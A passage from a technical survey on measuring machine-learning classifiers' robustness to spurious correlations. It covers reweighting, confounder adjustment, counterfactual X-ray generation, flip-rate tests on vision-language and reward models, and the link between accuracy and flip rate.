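The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that every relevant combination of core feature and nuisance value occurs in the data. Strong confounding reduces the number of examples with the combinations needed to separate the effect of colour from the effect of shape. Suppose that only 5 of the 500 images with shape 1 have colour 0, and only 5 of the 500 with shape 0 have colour 1. Each of the 5 rare images with shape 1 then gets a weight of 0.1, which is 99 times the weight of a common one, so together these five images carry half of the total weight in the estimate for shape 1.

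If a combination never occurs, the algorithm skips it. Suppose every object with shape 1 has colour 1 and every object with shape 0 has colour 0. Each shape then has only one cell to compare. If the tester rescales the weights to sum to 1, the distance is zero for any classifier, and even one that uses only colour gets a perfect IRS of 1. Without rescaling, the weights in step 3 sum to only 0.5, and the shape-only classifier would show a disagreement of 0.375 on shape 1 even though it ignores colour. Testers should therefore report which cells were empty along with the score.

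If only one of the four cells were empty, the tester could estimate it by assuming that colour shifts the log-odds equally for both shapes. That assumption holds for the colour-following classifier, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for classifiers in general.

### Why an estimated maximum is too high

Even when every cell contains some images, the largest difference between cell averages tends to overstate the true one. In any sample, the highest cell average is at least as high as the average of the cell whose true value is highest. That cell's average is correct in expectation, so

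$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_c \hat m_c\big] \;\ge\; \max_c m_c$$

where $m_c$ is the true average for colour $c$ and $\hat m_c$ is its estimate. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives this proof for reinforcement learning, where the same bias makes programs overrate their best option.

The bias can be large. Suppose a classifier ignores colour entirely, but its outputs for objects of one shape have a standard deviation of 0.2 for other reasons. The average of $n$ images then has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is:

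| Images per colour | 2 colours | 10 colours | 20 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.062 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.037 |

The true gap is zero in every cell of this table. Even a large dataset can have small cells, and noise in those cells pushes the estimate up, while empty cells push it down. Both problems are worst for the rare combinations that a worst-case measure is meant to catch. Large datasets therefore need care too, although Suter and colleagues say that their maximum is not generally vulnerable to outliers, because it compares averages, and that only small datasets need special care.

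*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same bias in common measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between social groups. In the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, added more sampling noise, so its intervals missed the true value far too often.

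One solution is to measure the variance between groups instead of the extremes. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the mean squared standard error, so a tester can subtract that amount, plus a further correction when bootstrapping. On the Adult data, differences between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

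No such correction exists for a maximum in general, because a maximum has no general unbiased estimator, as *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains. A tester can use half of the data to find the pair of colours with the largest gap and the other half to measure that gap, but the result tends to be too low because the chosen pair may not have the largest true gap. The tester can also repeatedly shuffle the colour records among images of the same shape and recompute the maximum to see how large a gap noise alone would produce.

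### Reweighting by label and nuisance

Another approach is to reweight the whole dataset so that the nuisance no longer predicts the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the result the *nuisance-randomised distribution*. For a label $y$ and a nuisance value $z$, each example gets the weight

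$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

In the shape-and-colour data, images whose colour agrees with the label get a weight of $0.5/0.82 \approx 0.61$, and the others get $0.5/0.18 \approx 2.78$. After weighting, colour and label agree half the time. Shape depends only on the label, so colour is no longer related to shape either. A simple comparison of average outputs then gives the correct gaps of 0.535 and 0. On the weighted data, the colour-following classifier's accuracy drops from 82% to 50%, while the shape-only classifier's stays at 75%.

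These weights do not require a record of the core feature. They also work when the nuisance is complicated, such as all the pixels at the edge of a picture, for which almost every cell would contain a single image. A model that predicts the label from the nuisance provides $p(y \mid z)$. The model may memorise the labels of its training examples, so it should not be used to weight them. Puli and colleagues therefore use *cross-fitting*, weighting each part of the data with a model trained on the rest.

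Reweighting still requires overlap, because a combination of colour and label that never occurs has no images to weight. It also makes the data less informative. By a standard approximation, 1,000 weighted images from the example carry as much information as about 590 unweighted ones. If colour agreed with the label 99% of the time, that number would fall to about 40.

Puli and colleagues developed the weights for use in training. They tested their method, *nuisance-randomised distillation* (NuRD), on three tasks where a nuisance matched the label about 90% of the time in the training data and the relationship was reversed in the test data.

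| Task | Nuisance given to NuRD | ERM | NuRD | Best reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Border of the photograph | 66% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Border of the X-ray | 37% | 61% | unknown |

The border contains only part of the background and only some of a scanner's effects on the image, but using it still removed much of the harm. The bird and X-ray test sets had only 400 images each, so those figures are approximate.

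Weighting the training examples alone does not guarantee that a classifier will not depend on the nuisance. Suppose one measurement is the label minus the nuisance, another is the label plus the nuisance, and both are noisy. Each helps predict the label even when the nuisance is random, but a classifier that gives them unequal weight will still depend on the nuisance. Adding the two measurements cancels the nuisance. NuRD's distillation step looks for combinations like this sum, for which also knowing the nuisance would not help predict the label.

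### When the confounder is predicted or unknown

Sometimes nobody has recorded the factor that a tester needs to adjust for, but another model can predict it. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, studied classifiers that use people's tweets to predict whether they live in New York or Los Angeles. In the training data, location correlated with gender. Their form of back-door adjustment gives the classifier gender as an extra input during training, then averages its predictions over both genders:

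$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z)$$

With accurate gender records, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where the correlation was weak. When Landeiro and Culotta corrupted 20% of the records, the standard deviation of F1 across test sets with different correlations rose from 0.028 to 0.062.

Errors in recording a confounder weaken the record's correlation with other variables, so adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding. If 10% of the shape records in the example were wrong, comparing colours within each recorded shape would reduce the shape-only classifier's measured gap from 0.16 to about 0.06, when the true gap is zero.

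Landeiro and Culotta's best remedy estimates the true correlation between gender and location from the gender predictor's error rate, then changes some of the predicted genders until their correlation with location matches the estimate. This cut the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021 with their best gender predictor (F1 of 0.78), but raised it from 0.072 to 0.124 with a weaker one (F1 of 0.56). Discarding uncertain predictions helped much less, and requiring 90% confidence removed about half of the training data.

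A tester who knows the error rates can also correct the estimate directly. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification of Patient Smoking Status* (2024) uses a method called *matrix adjustment* to do this for smoking status predicted by a language model. In the shape example, 62.8% of the images with colour 1 would be recorded as shape 1. If 10% of the records are wrong for each shape, the true share is $(0.628 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.66$. Similar equations recover the average output for each true shape if the errors depend only on the shape. Landeiro and Culotta rejected this method because it does not scale to inputs with many dimensions, such as text. That matters less when testing a finished classifier, because its output is a single number.

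If the confounder is neither recorded nor predictable, the data do not determine the effect without further assumptions. Srivastava and colleagues used their crowdworkers' explanations in place of the confounder. They converted the explanations into vectors, so that similar explanations were close together, and trained a model to perform well even on its worst sizeable subgroup, with subgroups defined by the inputs and explanations. They prove that the explanations do not have to name the confounder, as long as distances between them roughly track differences in it.

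They tested this on handwritten digits, with 10% of the training images rotated and every test image upside down. Ordinary training reached 43% accuracy, the crowdworkers' explanations raised it to 48%, and the true rotations raised it to 52%. Shuffling the explanations among the images reduced accuracy to 42%, so the benefit came from their content. Another model predicted whether police stops in New York led to arrests, and was trained mostly on Manhattan data and tested on Brooklyn data. Its gain was smaller, from 60.5% to 62%. These experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show that such explanations are good enough to estimate a worst-case prediction change.

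### Why images and labels are not enough

All of these estimates require someone to say which factor is the nuisance, or at least what it might be. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that a learning algorithm cannot identify the nuisance from inputs and labels alone. For any algorithm, there is a set of distributions such that one fixed classifier is 90% accurate on all of them, but the algorithm, trained on data from one, does no better than chance on another.

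The proof uses a label that is $-1$ or $1$ equally often, and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that take the same two values. In one family of distributions, $x_1$ is the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every distribution. The nuisance is $x_2$, which agrees with the label at a rate $\rho$ that varies from 0 to 1 across the family. In the other family, $x_1$ and $x_2$ swap roles. When $\rho = 0.9$, both inputs agree with the label 90% of the time and the two families produce exactly the same data, so an algorithm trained on those data cannot determine which family they came from.

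It also cannot choose a classifier that is safe for both families. Puli and colleagues check all 16 ways to label the four possible inputs on the first family with $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1$, and only the rule "predict $x_1$" beats 50% in both cases. In the other family $x_1$ is the nuisance, so the same rule is always wrong when $\rho = 0$.

The shape-and-colour data are ambiguous in the same way. They are equally consistent with shape being 75% reliable everywhere while colour's reliability varies, and with colour being 82% reliable everywhere while shape's reliability varies.

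Several kinds of outside knowledge can settle the question. A person can name the nuisance and record it, as NuRD requires. A second dataset can help if the nuisance has a different relationship with the label there, because the two families then produce different data. Some methods instead assume that ordinary training relies on the nuisance. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains one model by ERM, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Its settings still need tuning on data with recorded nuisances.

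Puli and colleagues propose using knowledge of the core feature instead. Cutting a photograph into patches and shuffling them destroys the shape of a bird but preserves the water or trees in the background. If a model can still predict the label from the shuffled picture, it must be using the nuisance, and its predictions can stand in for $p(y \mid z)$ in the weights. On bird photographs and a language task, this kind of method closed more than 80% of the gap in test performance between ERM and methods that knew the nuisance. It works less well when a core feature is small enough to survive the shuffling, as a beak may be. A corruption that destroys everything also fails, because it leaves no nuisance to detect.

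The most direct outside knowledge comes from examples in which the nuisance was set deliberately. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, mixed such interventional examples into artificial training sets. When the core feature was easy to learn, models trained in the ordinary way relied on the spurious feature only once the share of interventional examples fell to around 1%. When the core feature could not fully determine the label, as with shape in a shape-and-colour dataset, models needed more interventional examples to become robust. Larger models were more prone to use the spurious feature when those examples were scarce.

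## What do tests with edited or generated inputs show?

A tester who can repaint an object can run the classifier on both versions of the image and compare the outputs, instead of inferring the new colour's effect from other objects. This gives $\Delta(x)$ for a single input, which adjustment cannot do, and it works even when the dataset has no objects of that shape in that colour. But the two versions must differ only in the nuisance factor and whatever it causes.

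### Making the second version

Some edits follow a simple rule, such as replacing "pizza" with "movie" in a review or brightening a photograph by a fixed amount. These edits are easy to make and check, but most nuisance factors can't be changed by a simple rule. For example, nobody can write down which pixels of an X-ray would differ if another hospital had taken it.

A rendering program draws an image from a list of factors, so it can produce exact pairs, such as two images of the same object that differ only in colour. But a classifier may behave differently on rendered images than on photographs. Pasting is a compromise between rendering and photography. Each image in Waterbirds, a standard dataset, is a photographed bird pasted onto a background of land or water, so a tester can put the same bird on both.

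For a factor such as age or hospital, testers usually need a generator, a neural network that produces images. A generator built on a causal model works in three steps, abduction, action and prediction. Suppose an image's brightness is 40, plus 10 if it came from scanner B, plus an amount specific to the patient. One patient's image from scanner B has a brightness of 57.

1. **Abduction:** infer the patient's own amount, $57 - 40 - 10 = 7$.
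2. **Action:** set the scanner to A.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the brightness, $40 + 7 = 47$.

A real generator does this with thousands of numbers, and it has to learn the scanner's effect from data. Without the first step, it would produce an image of a different patient.

It would also reintroduce the confounding. Suppose a generator trained on the shape-and-colour data draws a new image of the requested colour. Because shape and colour are correlated in those data, the new image would have a different shape 55% of the time, so even the shape-only classifier would have a flip rate of 55%.

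*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) used generated images to counter correlations in training data. Earlier researchers had added images freshly sampled from a generator, which only reproduced the training set's correlations. Mao and colleagues instead adjusted the generator's internal values in directions that changed the viewpoint or background. They chose the directions in the same way for every category, so that these changes did not depend on the label. A network trained with these images reached 39.3% accuracy on ObjectNet, a test set of objects in unusual positions and places, which was over nine percentage points above the published benchmark.

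### Sixteen versions of each chest X-ray

Ibrahim and colleagues use a causal generator for testing. Let $x_i(a)$ be patient $i$'s X-ray with age and sex set to $a$, let $q$ be the tester's chosen distribution over $a$, and let $L_i(a)$ be the classifier's loss on that version. Their method, *counterfactual marginalisation*, averages the prediction over the versions:

$$\bar p_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\big[f(x_i(a))\big]$$

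The table lists their main measures, which they calculate for each patient and then average. The last column shows the values for an invented healthy patient. The classifier gives this patient's original image a disease probability of 0.2, and gives the four versions of it 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Measure | Definition for one patient | Needs the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Chance that the decision on a version differs from the decision on the original | no | 25% |
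| Variance | Variance of $f(x_i(a))$ over the versions | no | 0.037 |
| Marginal risk | Loss of the averaged prediction $\bar p_i$ | yes | 0.32 |
| Expected risk | Average of $L_i(a)$ | yes | 0.37 |
| Tail risk, worst half | Average of $L_i(a)$ over the worst half of the versions | yes | 0.57 |
| Worst-case risk | Largest $L_i(a)$ | yes | 0.92 |

The worst-case risk includes errors that are the same on every version, unlike the worst-case prediction change, which is 0.5 for this patient.

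The task was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in two large collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Ibrahim and colleagues generated 16 versions of each patient, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. They balanced the main test sets so that the disease was equally common in both sexes and in three age groups, which meant that using sex could not help a classifier on those sets.

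They compared an ordinary classifier with nine that they had deliberately biased. Three of these add 0.5, 1 or 2 to the log-odds of disease whenever the patient is female. This leaves the ranking of patients within each sex unchanged, so an AUC computed separately for men and women cannot detect it. For another three, they deleted 80%, 90% or 95% of the ill men and healthy women from the training data. For the last three, they deleted images of ill younger patients and healthy older ones in a similar way, at three strengths. These are the results on CheXpert, averaged over three training runs:

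| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Expected risk | Tail risk, worst 10% | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.444 | 0.594 | 1.549 | 1.852 |
| Women +0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 | 1.597 | 1.845 |
| Women +1 | 0.443 | 0.771 | 1.699 | 1.962 |
| Women +2 | 0.502 | 0.919 | 1.716 | 1.997 |
| Sex bias, 80% | 0.453 | 0.687 | 1.991 | 1.390 |
| Sex bias, 90% | 0.452 | 0.699 | 1.968 | 2.338 |
| Sex bias, 95% | 0.443 | 0.699 | 1.982 | 2.361 |
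| Age bias, 80% | 0.494 | 0.750 | 1.817 | 2.111 |
| Age bias, 90% | 0.509 | 0.754 | 2.007 | 2.340 |
| Age bias, 95% | 0.512 | 0.758 | 2.495 | 2.893 |
| **Steps in the right direction, of 9** | **6.33** | **8.66** | **8.00** | **7.33** |

The ordinary risk, which is the loss on the original images, is a poor guide to bias. It is slightly lower for the classifier with the strongest sex bias than for the unbiased one. The last row shows how often each measure rose when the bias did. Each kind of bias was increased in three steps. Over the three runs, the ordinary risk rose in 19 of 27 steps, the expected risk in 26 and the worst-case risk in 22.

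The worst-case risk also scored 7.33 in the other two experiments, one trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR and one trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The expected risk scored 8.00 and 8.33 in these experiments, and the ordinary risk 7.00 and 6.66. The worst-case risk therefore did better than the ordinary risk in every experiment, but when the model was trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the difference was only 0.33, a single step in 27.

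### Why the maximum tracked bias less well

A maximum is more sensitive to the generator's mistakes than an average. If each version independently had a 2% chance of being badly wrong, 28% of patients would have at least one bad version among their 16. That version could determine the maximum, but it would have only one-sixteenth of the weight in an average.

The range of ages also matters, because editing a 60-year-old's X-ray to look like a 20-year-old's is a large change and the result may not resemble any real X-ray. Even the unbiased classifier has a worst-case risk of 1.852, about four times its ordinary risk, so most of the worst-case risk measured for the biased classifiers comes from something other than the planted biases.

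The maximum loss also does not reflect changes in the loss on the other 15 versions. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds for women raises the loss on every female version of a healthy patient, and so raises the average, but the maximum does not change if a male version still has the highest loss.

A clerical error may explain part of the gap. The worst-case risk for the 80% sex bias is 1.390, but the average over that classifier's worst 10% of versions is 1.991, and a maximum cannot be lower than an average of the highest values. Replacing 1.390 with any figure between 1.991 and 2.338 would make the worst-case column rise in eight of the nine steps instead of seven. Ibrahim and colleagues do not say whether they used 1.390 to calculate the 7.33.

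The first two rows contain another sign of trouble. The loss is a convex function of the log-odds. If the three classifiers with an offset use the same networks and generated images as the unbiased one, as their definition implies, the expected risk at +0.5 cannot exceed 0.68, the midpoint of the risks at 0 and +1. The table lists 0.724. The order of the measures is therefore more believable than the size of the differences.

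The offset classifiers are also an easy test. The offset depends on the sex the tester enters, not on the image, so a third of the steps would probably be correct even if the generator's "female" X-rays looked exactly like its male ones. Only the classifiers trained on biased data have to detect sex or age from the pixels.

### Sensitivity without labels

The flip rate and the variance are useful because a hospital can compute them before anyone has diagnosed the patients. Ibrahim and colleagues compared such measures with the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups, a standard measure that needs labels. The two kinds of measure correlated strongly across seven classifiers and three runs. The researchers left out the offset classifiers, whose AUC gaps between the sexes cannot change.

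A flip rate's absolute level is harder to interpret. In the experiment that crossed from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, the unbiased classifier had a flip rate of 14.3%, compared with 15.8% for the classifier with the strongest sex bias and 24.3% for the one that added 2 to women's log-odds. Some of the 14.3% may come from real dependence on age and sex, and some from flaws in the generated images. Regenerating each X-ray with the patient's own age and sex would separate these two causes, but Ibrahim and colleagues do not report that control.

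Generated images can also make estimates more precise. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, an ordinary test estimates the classifier's average output for that group from a tenth of the images. With a generator, a tester can create a version of every image as if the patient belonged to the group, and average over all of these versions. This cuts the standard error by about two thirds if the generator adds little noise. However, it estimates the average output under an intervention, which in confounded data differs from the average among the group's actual members.

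### Slightly brighter photographs

Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, also change their answers after small edits to the images. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) brightened or darkened physics pictures by about half a photographic stop. They drew 15 such changes for each picture and asked the same question each time. They counted a picture as flipped if any of the 15 changed the answer.

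| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Pictures with a changed answer | Lowest average chance of a change per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 6.3% |

Half a stop of exposure does not change the physics in a diagram, so this edit changes only a nuisance feature. The flip rates look high partly because a picture counts as flipped if any of 15 attempts flips it. The last column gives the lowest average chance of a flip per attempt that would produce these rates, if the attempts on a picture are independent. An image-processing pipeline that alters each picture once would produce a flip rate closer to the last column, though the rate could be well above it if the flips are concentrated in a few pictures.

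Randomness in the models could also produce flips. A model with a 0.7% chance of changing its answer each time it was shown an identical picture would reach 9.6% after 15 tries. Jung and colleagues ruled this out for the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, by making them deterministic, and a repeat of one complete experiment reproduced all 1,040 answers. Users usually cannot make closed models deterministic, so the closed models' rates need a baseline from repeated questions about unchanged pictures.

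Of the 41 pictures that flipped GPT-5.5's answer, 31 also flipped Qwen's. This overlap suggests that the flips depend partly on the pictures or questions, but random flips would also be most common on questions that every model finds hard. On the altered pictures that flipped their answers, the two open models were right only about 30% of the time, so most of the changes were not harmless.

A flip here shows that the answer depended on brightness, but not that brightness was correlated with the answers in the training data, a correlation that seems unlikely for physics questions. A worst-case prediction change reflects any dependence on the nuisance factor, whether from a spurious correlation or general instability.

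### Scenes with and without a misleading cue

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations behind a model's errors. For example, an open umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining when the picture shows sunshine. The researchers started with 11,225 questions about real images that GPT-4o had got wrong. They asked GPT-4o, and then human annotators, which errors were due to a misleading cue, and this left 194 questions.

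For each of these, they wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without, and generated ten images from each. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 kinds of cue.

They then tested 15 models from early 2025 or before. On the 124 original images, the best model scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 23% to 51% on the generated images with the cue, and from 64% to 85% on randomly chosen questions from the same sources.

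These scores exaggerate the problem because the original questions were ones a strong model had already failed. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on them, which is above zero only because some of its answers changed when Yang and colleagues asked again. SpuriVerse and the random set also contain different questions, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of adding a cue.

The images with and without the cue come closer to an intervention, but they show different scenes rather than edited versions of the same scene. With only ten images of each kind, chance alone can produce a large drop in accuracy. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each image, with or without the cue, would show a drop of 30 points or more 13% of the time. With three such models, the chance that at least one shows such a drop is about 35% if their errors are independent. Chance drops this large are much less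 likely on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Still, some of the 124 cues may have little effect.

Warning the models about misleading cues helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score on the generated images from 43% to 58%. Training on generated images with misleading cues helped much more. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions whose cues it had not seen in training.

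But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for some of their usual performance. Another possibility is that the model learned to reject the answer the cue pointed to, because that answer was always wrong in this training set. Such a model would still depend on the cue. Accuracy on misleading images cannot distinguish it from a model that ignores the cue, but adding and removing the cue in the same scene would.

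### Taking the image away

Other tests remove information from the input. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. Developers use these scores to train other models. The researchers trained one reward model on each of three datasets of answer pairs and measured how often each preferred the better answer. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the same dataset and dropped by only 2.8 points when they removed the images at test time.

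The text alone was nearly enough to identify the better answer. In one dataset, the builders made the worse answers by inserting false details into good ones, and these details often had nothing to do with the question. A model could learn to mark down irrelevant details without checking them against the image. A text-only model still did well after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the answers, so length was not the main cue.

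A model might use the image whenever it has one and rely on the text otherwise, so removing the image does not show what the model does when the image is there. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a text-only model on the same data and used it to split the other datasets into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. The reward model that received the images was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the pairs it got right.

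That is good evidence that the two models rely on similar cues, though some of the difference may arise because those pairs are harder for any model. A nuisance intervention would keep the image and the facts in both answers the same and change only the style or the amount of irrelevant description. In one such example from Li and colleagues, slight changes to the wording made the reward model prefer the worse answer.

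### Breaking the correlation instead of editing the input

Researchers can also control the correlation in the training data and test on data without it. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) did this for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The researchers trained networks to mark birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In one training set the background was unrelated to the type of bird, and in the other it matched 95% of the time. The two sets were nearly the same size, and every combination of bird type and background was equally common in the test images.

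With the stronger correlation, the share of bird pixels given the wrong bird's label rose from 4–6% to 10–13% across two network designs and four training methods. The share mislabeled as background hardly changed, from 2–4% to 3–5%. The networks still separated the bird from the background but gave it the wrong label, sometimes on only part of its body. In a similar experiment with cats indoors and dogs outdoors, label swaps became more common in six of the eight set-ups and less common in two.

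Since only the training correlation differed, it is a convincing explanation for the extra swaps on birds. But each test image appears with only one background, so the experiment measures the average harm from the correlation, not the change in any one prediction.

Planted correlations do not always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data with planted cues, such as an irrelevant date in correct answers. Raising the share of examples with such a cue from 10% to 90% made some models less accurate, but others stayed about the same or improved. A researcher could not tell from accuracy alone whether those other models had picked up the cue.

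### Pairs in which the answer should change

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, used pairs for the opposite purpose, to test whether models can detect harm that arises only from the combination of a picture and its caption. One of their examples shows a machine producing hundred-dollar bills with the caption "look like a million bucks", which hints at counterfeiting. The harmless counterpart in each pair has the same image with a different caption.

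The caption here is part of the core feature, so the prediction should flip for every pair. It flipped on fewer than half of the pairs for almost all combinations of model and prompt. The models got both members right in at most 35% of pairs. On pairs from another dataset, Hateful Memes, where the caption stayed the same and the image changed, that share was at most 25%.

Saha and colleagues also show why the direction of a flip matters. A new training method raised Qwen2.5-VL's flip rate on Hateful Memes from 18.5% to 30.9%, but most of the extra flips left at least one answer wrong, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%.

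A low flip rate is therefore a bad result in this test, although it is a good one in a nuisance test, where the two inputs differ but their meaning stays the same. For a harm classifier, a nuisance pair might differ in the caption's font or the picture's lighting. A classifier that labels everything harmless would never flip in either test, so a tester needs both kinds of pairs to tell whether a classifier is robust or just insensitive to all changes.

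### When an edit changes too much or too little

The main objection to all of these tests is that the edit may change the core feature or leave traces that affect the classifier's prediction. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give the example of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. An editing method that learns from such photographs may change hair colour and apparent gender together. Methods that search for any edit that changes the classifier's prediction also often find noise that no person would notice, instead of a meaningful change.

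The resulting error can make the measured change too large or too small. In the shape-and-colour example, the correct change in the colour-following classifier's output is 0.535. If an edit to the colour of an object of shape 1 and colour 1 also alters its shape, the output falls from 0.932 to 0.068, a measured change of 0.864. For an object of shape 1 and colour 0, the same mistake reduces the measured change to 0.206.

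An edit can also change too little. If a generator changes the obvious signs of sex in an X-ray but misses a subtle one that the classifier uses, the prediction will stay the same and the classifier will look robust. A small change in prediction is convincing evidence of robustness only if the edit changed the signs the classifier could have used.

An edit that removes an object can still leave a cue to its location. Achara and colleagues painted over each bird with a uniform colour to test their networks on the background alone. The networks still located the bird region well, and the researchers concluded that the background was enough to find it. A simpler explanation is that the networks used the outline of the uniform patch, which exactly matched the bird's.

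The most basic check on a generator, which the X-ray study lacked, is to regenerate each input without changing anything and measure how much the predictions change. A similar check is to change the nuisance factor and then change it back, since the result should match the original.

Another check is whether the edit changed the intended property. Bender and colleagues count a flip only if the edit changes the real classifier's prediction and measurably changes the intended property. For a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars, they found 40 such flips for a property that an automatic tool had labelled "tracks". The pairs of images showed that the label was misleading, because the property was really a central view down a receding track. This check doesn't rule out other changes to the image, so it still helps for someone to look at the pairs.

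A separate test is needed to check that the core feature survived the edit. Ibrahim and colleagues used a generator that is penalized during training if changing an effect also changes the cause its own predictor identifies. That should help, but a generator can learn to avoid the penalty and still produce images that mislead another predictor. An independent classifier, or a radiologist who does not know which images are edited, would be a better check. Yang and colleagues had people confirm that the generated scenes matched their descriptions, and Saha and colleagues had two annotators review every candidate.

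A tester can also try the method on classifiers whose dependence on the nuisance information is known. The output of a classifier that never receives this information should change very little, and the output of one trained to use it should change a lot. If the tester reports the maximum change, the images that produced the largest changes are the first to inspect by eye.

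## How does this differ from test error under distribution shift?

Most researchers who test robustness count a classifier's mistakes on labelled data from another source, such as a second hospital, without editing any inputs. Measuring this *shifted test error* requires neither a generator nor naming the nuisance factor first. Some of the papers that Bell and Wang surveyed define a spurious correlation as one that loses its predictive power when the distribution shifts. That definition merges how much a classifier relies on a nuisance factor with how many mistakes this reliance causes on a particular test set.

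In the shape-and-colour example, robustness to spurious correlations and test error under distribution shift can easily differ. Suppose we test both classifiers at new sites, where shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time but colour agrees at a different rate.

| Colour agrees with label | Colour-following: accuracy | Colour-following: flip rate | Shape-only: accuracy | Shape-only: flip rate |
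|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82%, as in training | 82% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 78% | 78% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 18% | 18% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The colour-following classifier is the same function in every row, yet its error ranges from 18% to 82%. At the site where colour agrees with the label 78% of the time, the correlation is weaker than in training, but the colour-following classifier still has the lower error of the two. A researcher whose only shifted test set came from that site would conclude that it is the more robust classifier.

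Error can also rise for reasons unrelated to the nuisance factor. If a site's camera is so poor that the visible shape agrees with the label only 60% of the time, the shape-only classifier's error rises from 25% to 40%, but its worst-case prediction change is still zero.

A classifier can even use colour without any effect on its accuracy. In the version of the example where shape is 95% reliable, colour moves the log-odds by 3.03 but never changes a decision, so accuracy is 95% whether colour agrees with the label 82% of the time or 18%. Only a measure that depends on the classifier's confidence reveals the difference. The average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, rises from 0.15 to 0.37 when agreement drops to 18%.

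### Helpful and harmful flips

If a tester changes only the nuisance factor in each test image, there is an exact relation between accuracy and the flip rate. Suppose there are two classes and the change leaves every correct label as it was. A prediction that flips must then go from wrong to right (a *helpful* flip) or from right to wrong (a *harmful* flip). A prediction that does not flip stays right or stays wrong. Let $H$ and $D$ be the shares of inputs with helpful and harmful flips, $F$ the flip rate, and $A$ and $A'$ the accuracy before and after the change. Then

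$$A' - A = H - D, \qquad F = H + D$$

and so

$$|A' - A| \le F$$

Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, and it changes by that much only if all flips are from correct to incorrect or all are from incorrect to correct. The table shows this for the colour-following classifier.

| Change to the images | Accuracy before | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
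| Swap every colour | 82% | 82% | 18% | 18% | 100% |
| Draw each colour at random | 82% | 41% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| Repaint from all colour 1 to all colour 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, every object starts in colour 1, so the classifier predicts label 1 every time and is correct on half of the objects. After the tester repaints them, the classifier predicts label 0 every time and is correct on the other half, so its accuracy stays the same even though every prediction has changed.

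With more than two classes, a prediction can also flip from one wrong answer to another. These flips raise the flip rate without affecting accuracy, so the bound still holds.

Accuracy also puts an upper limit on the flip rate. Two different predictions for the same case cannot both be right, so every flip involves at least one mistake:

$$F \le (1 - A) + (1 - A')$$

A classifier that is 97% accurate on both versions of the images can flip on at most 6% of them, so high accuracy under both colours is good evidence of robust decisions. Accuracy near 50% is no evidence either way. The flip rate can then be as high as 100%, as it is for the colour-following classifier.

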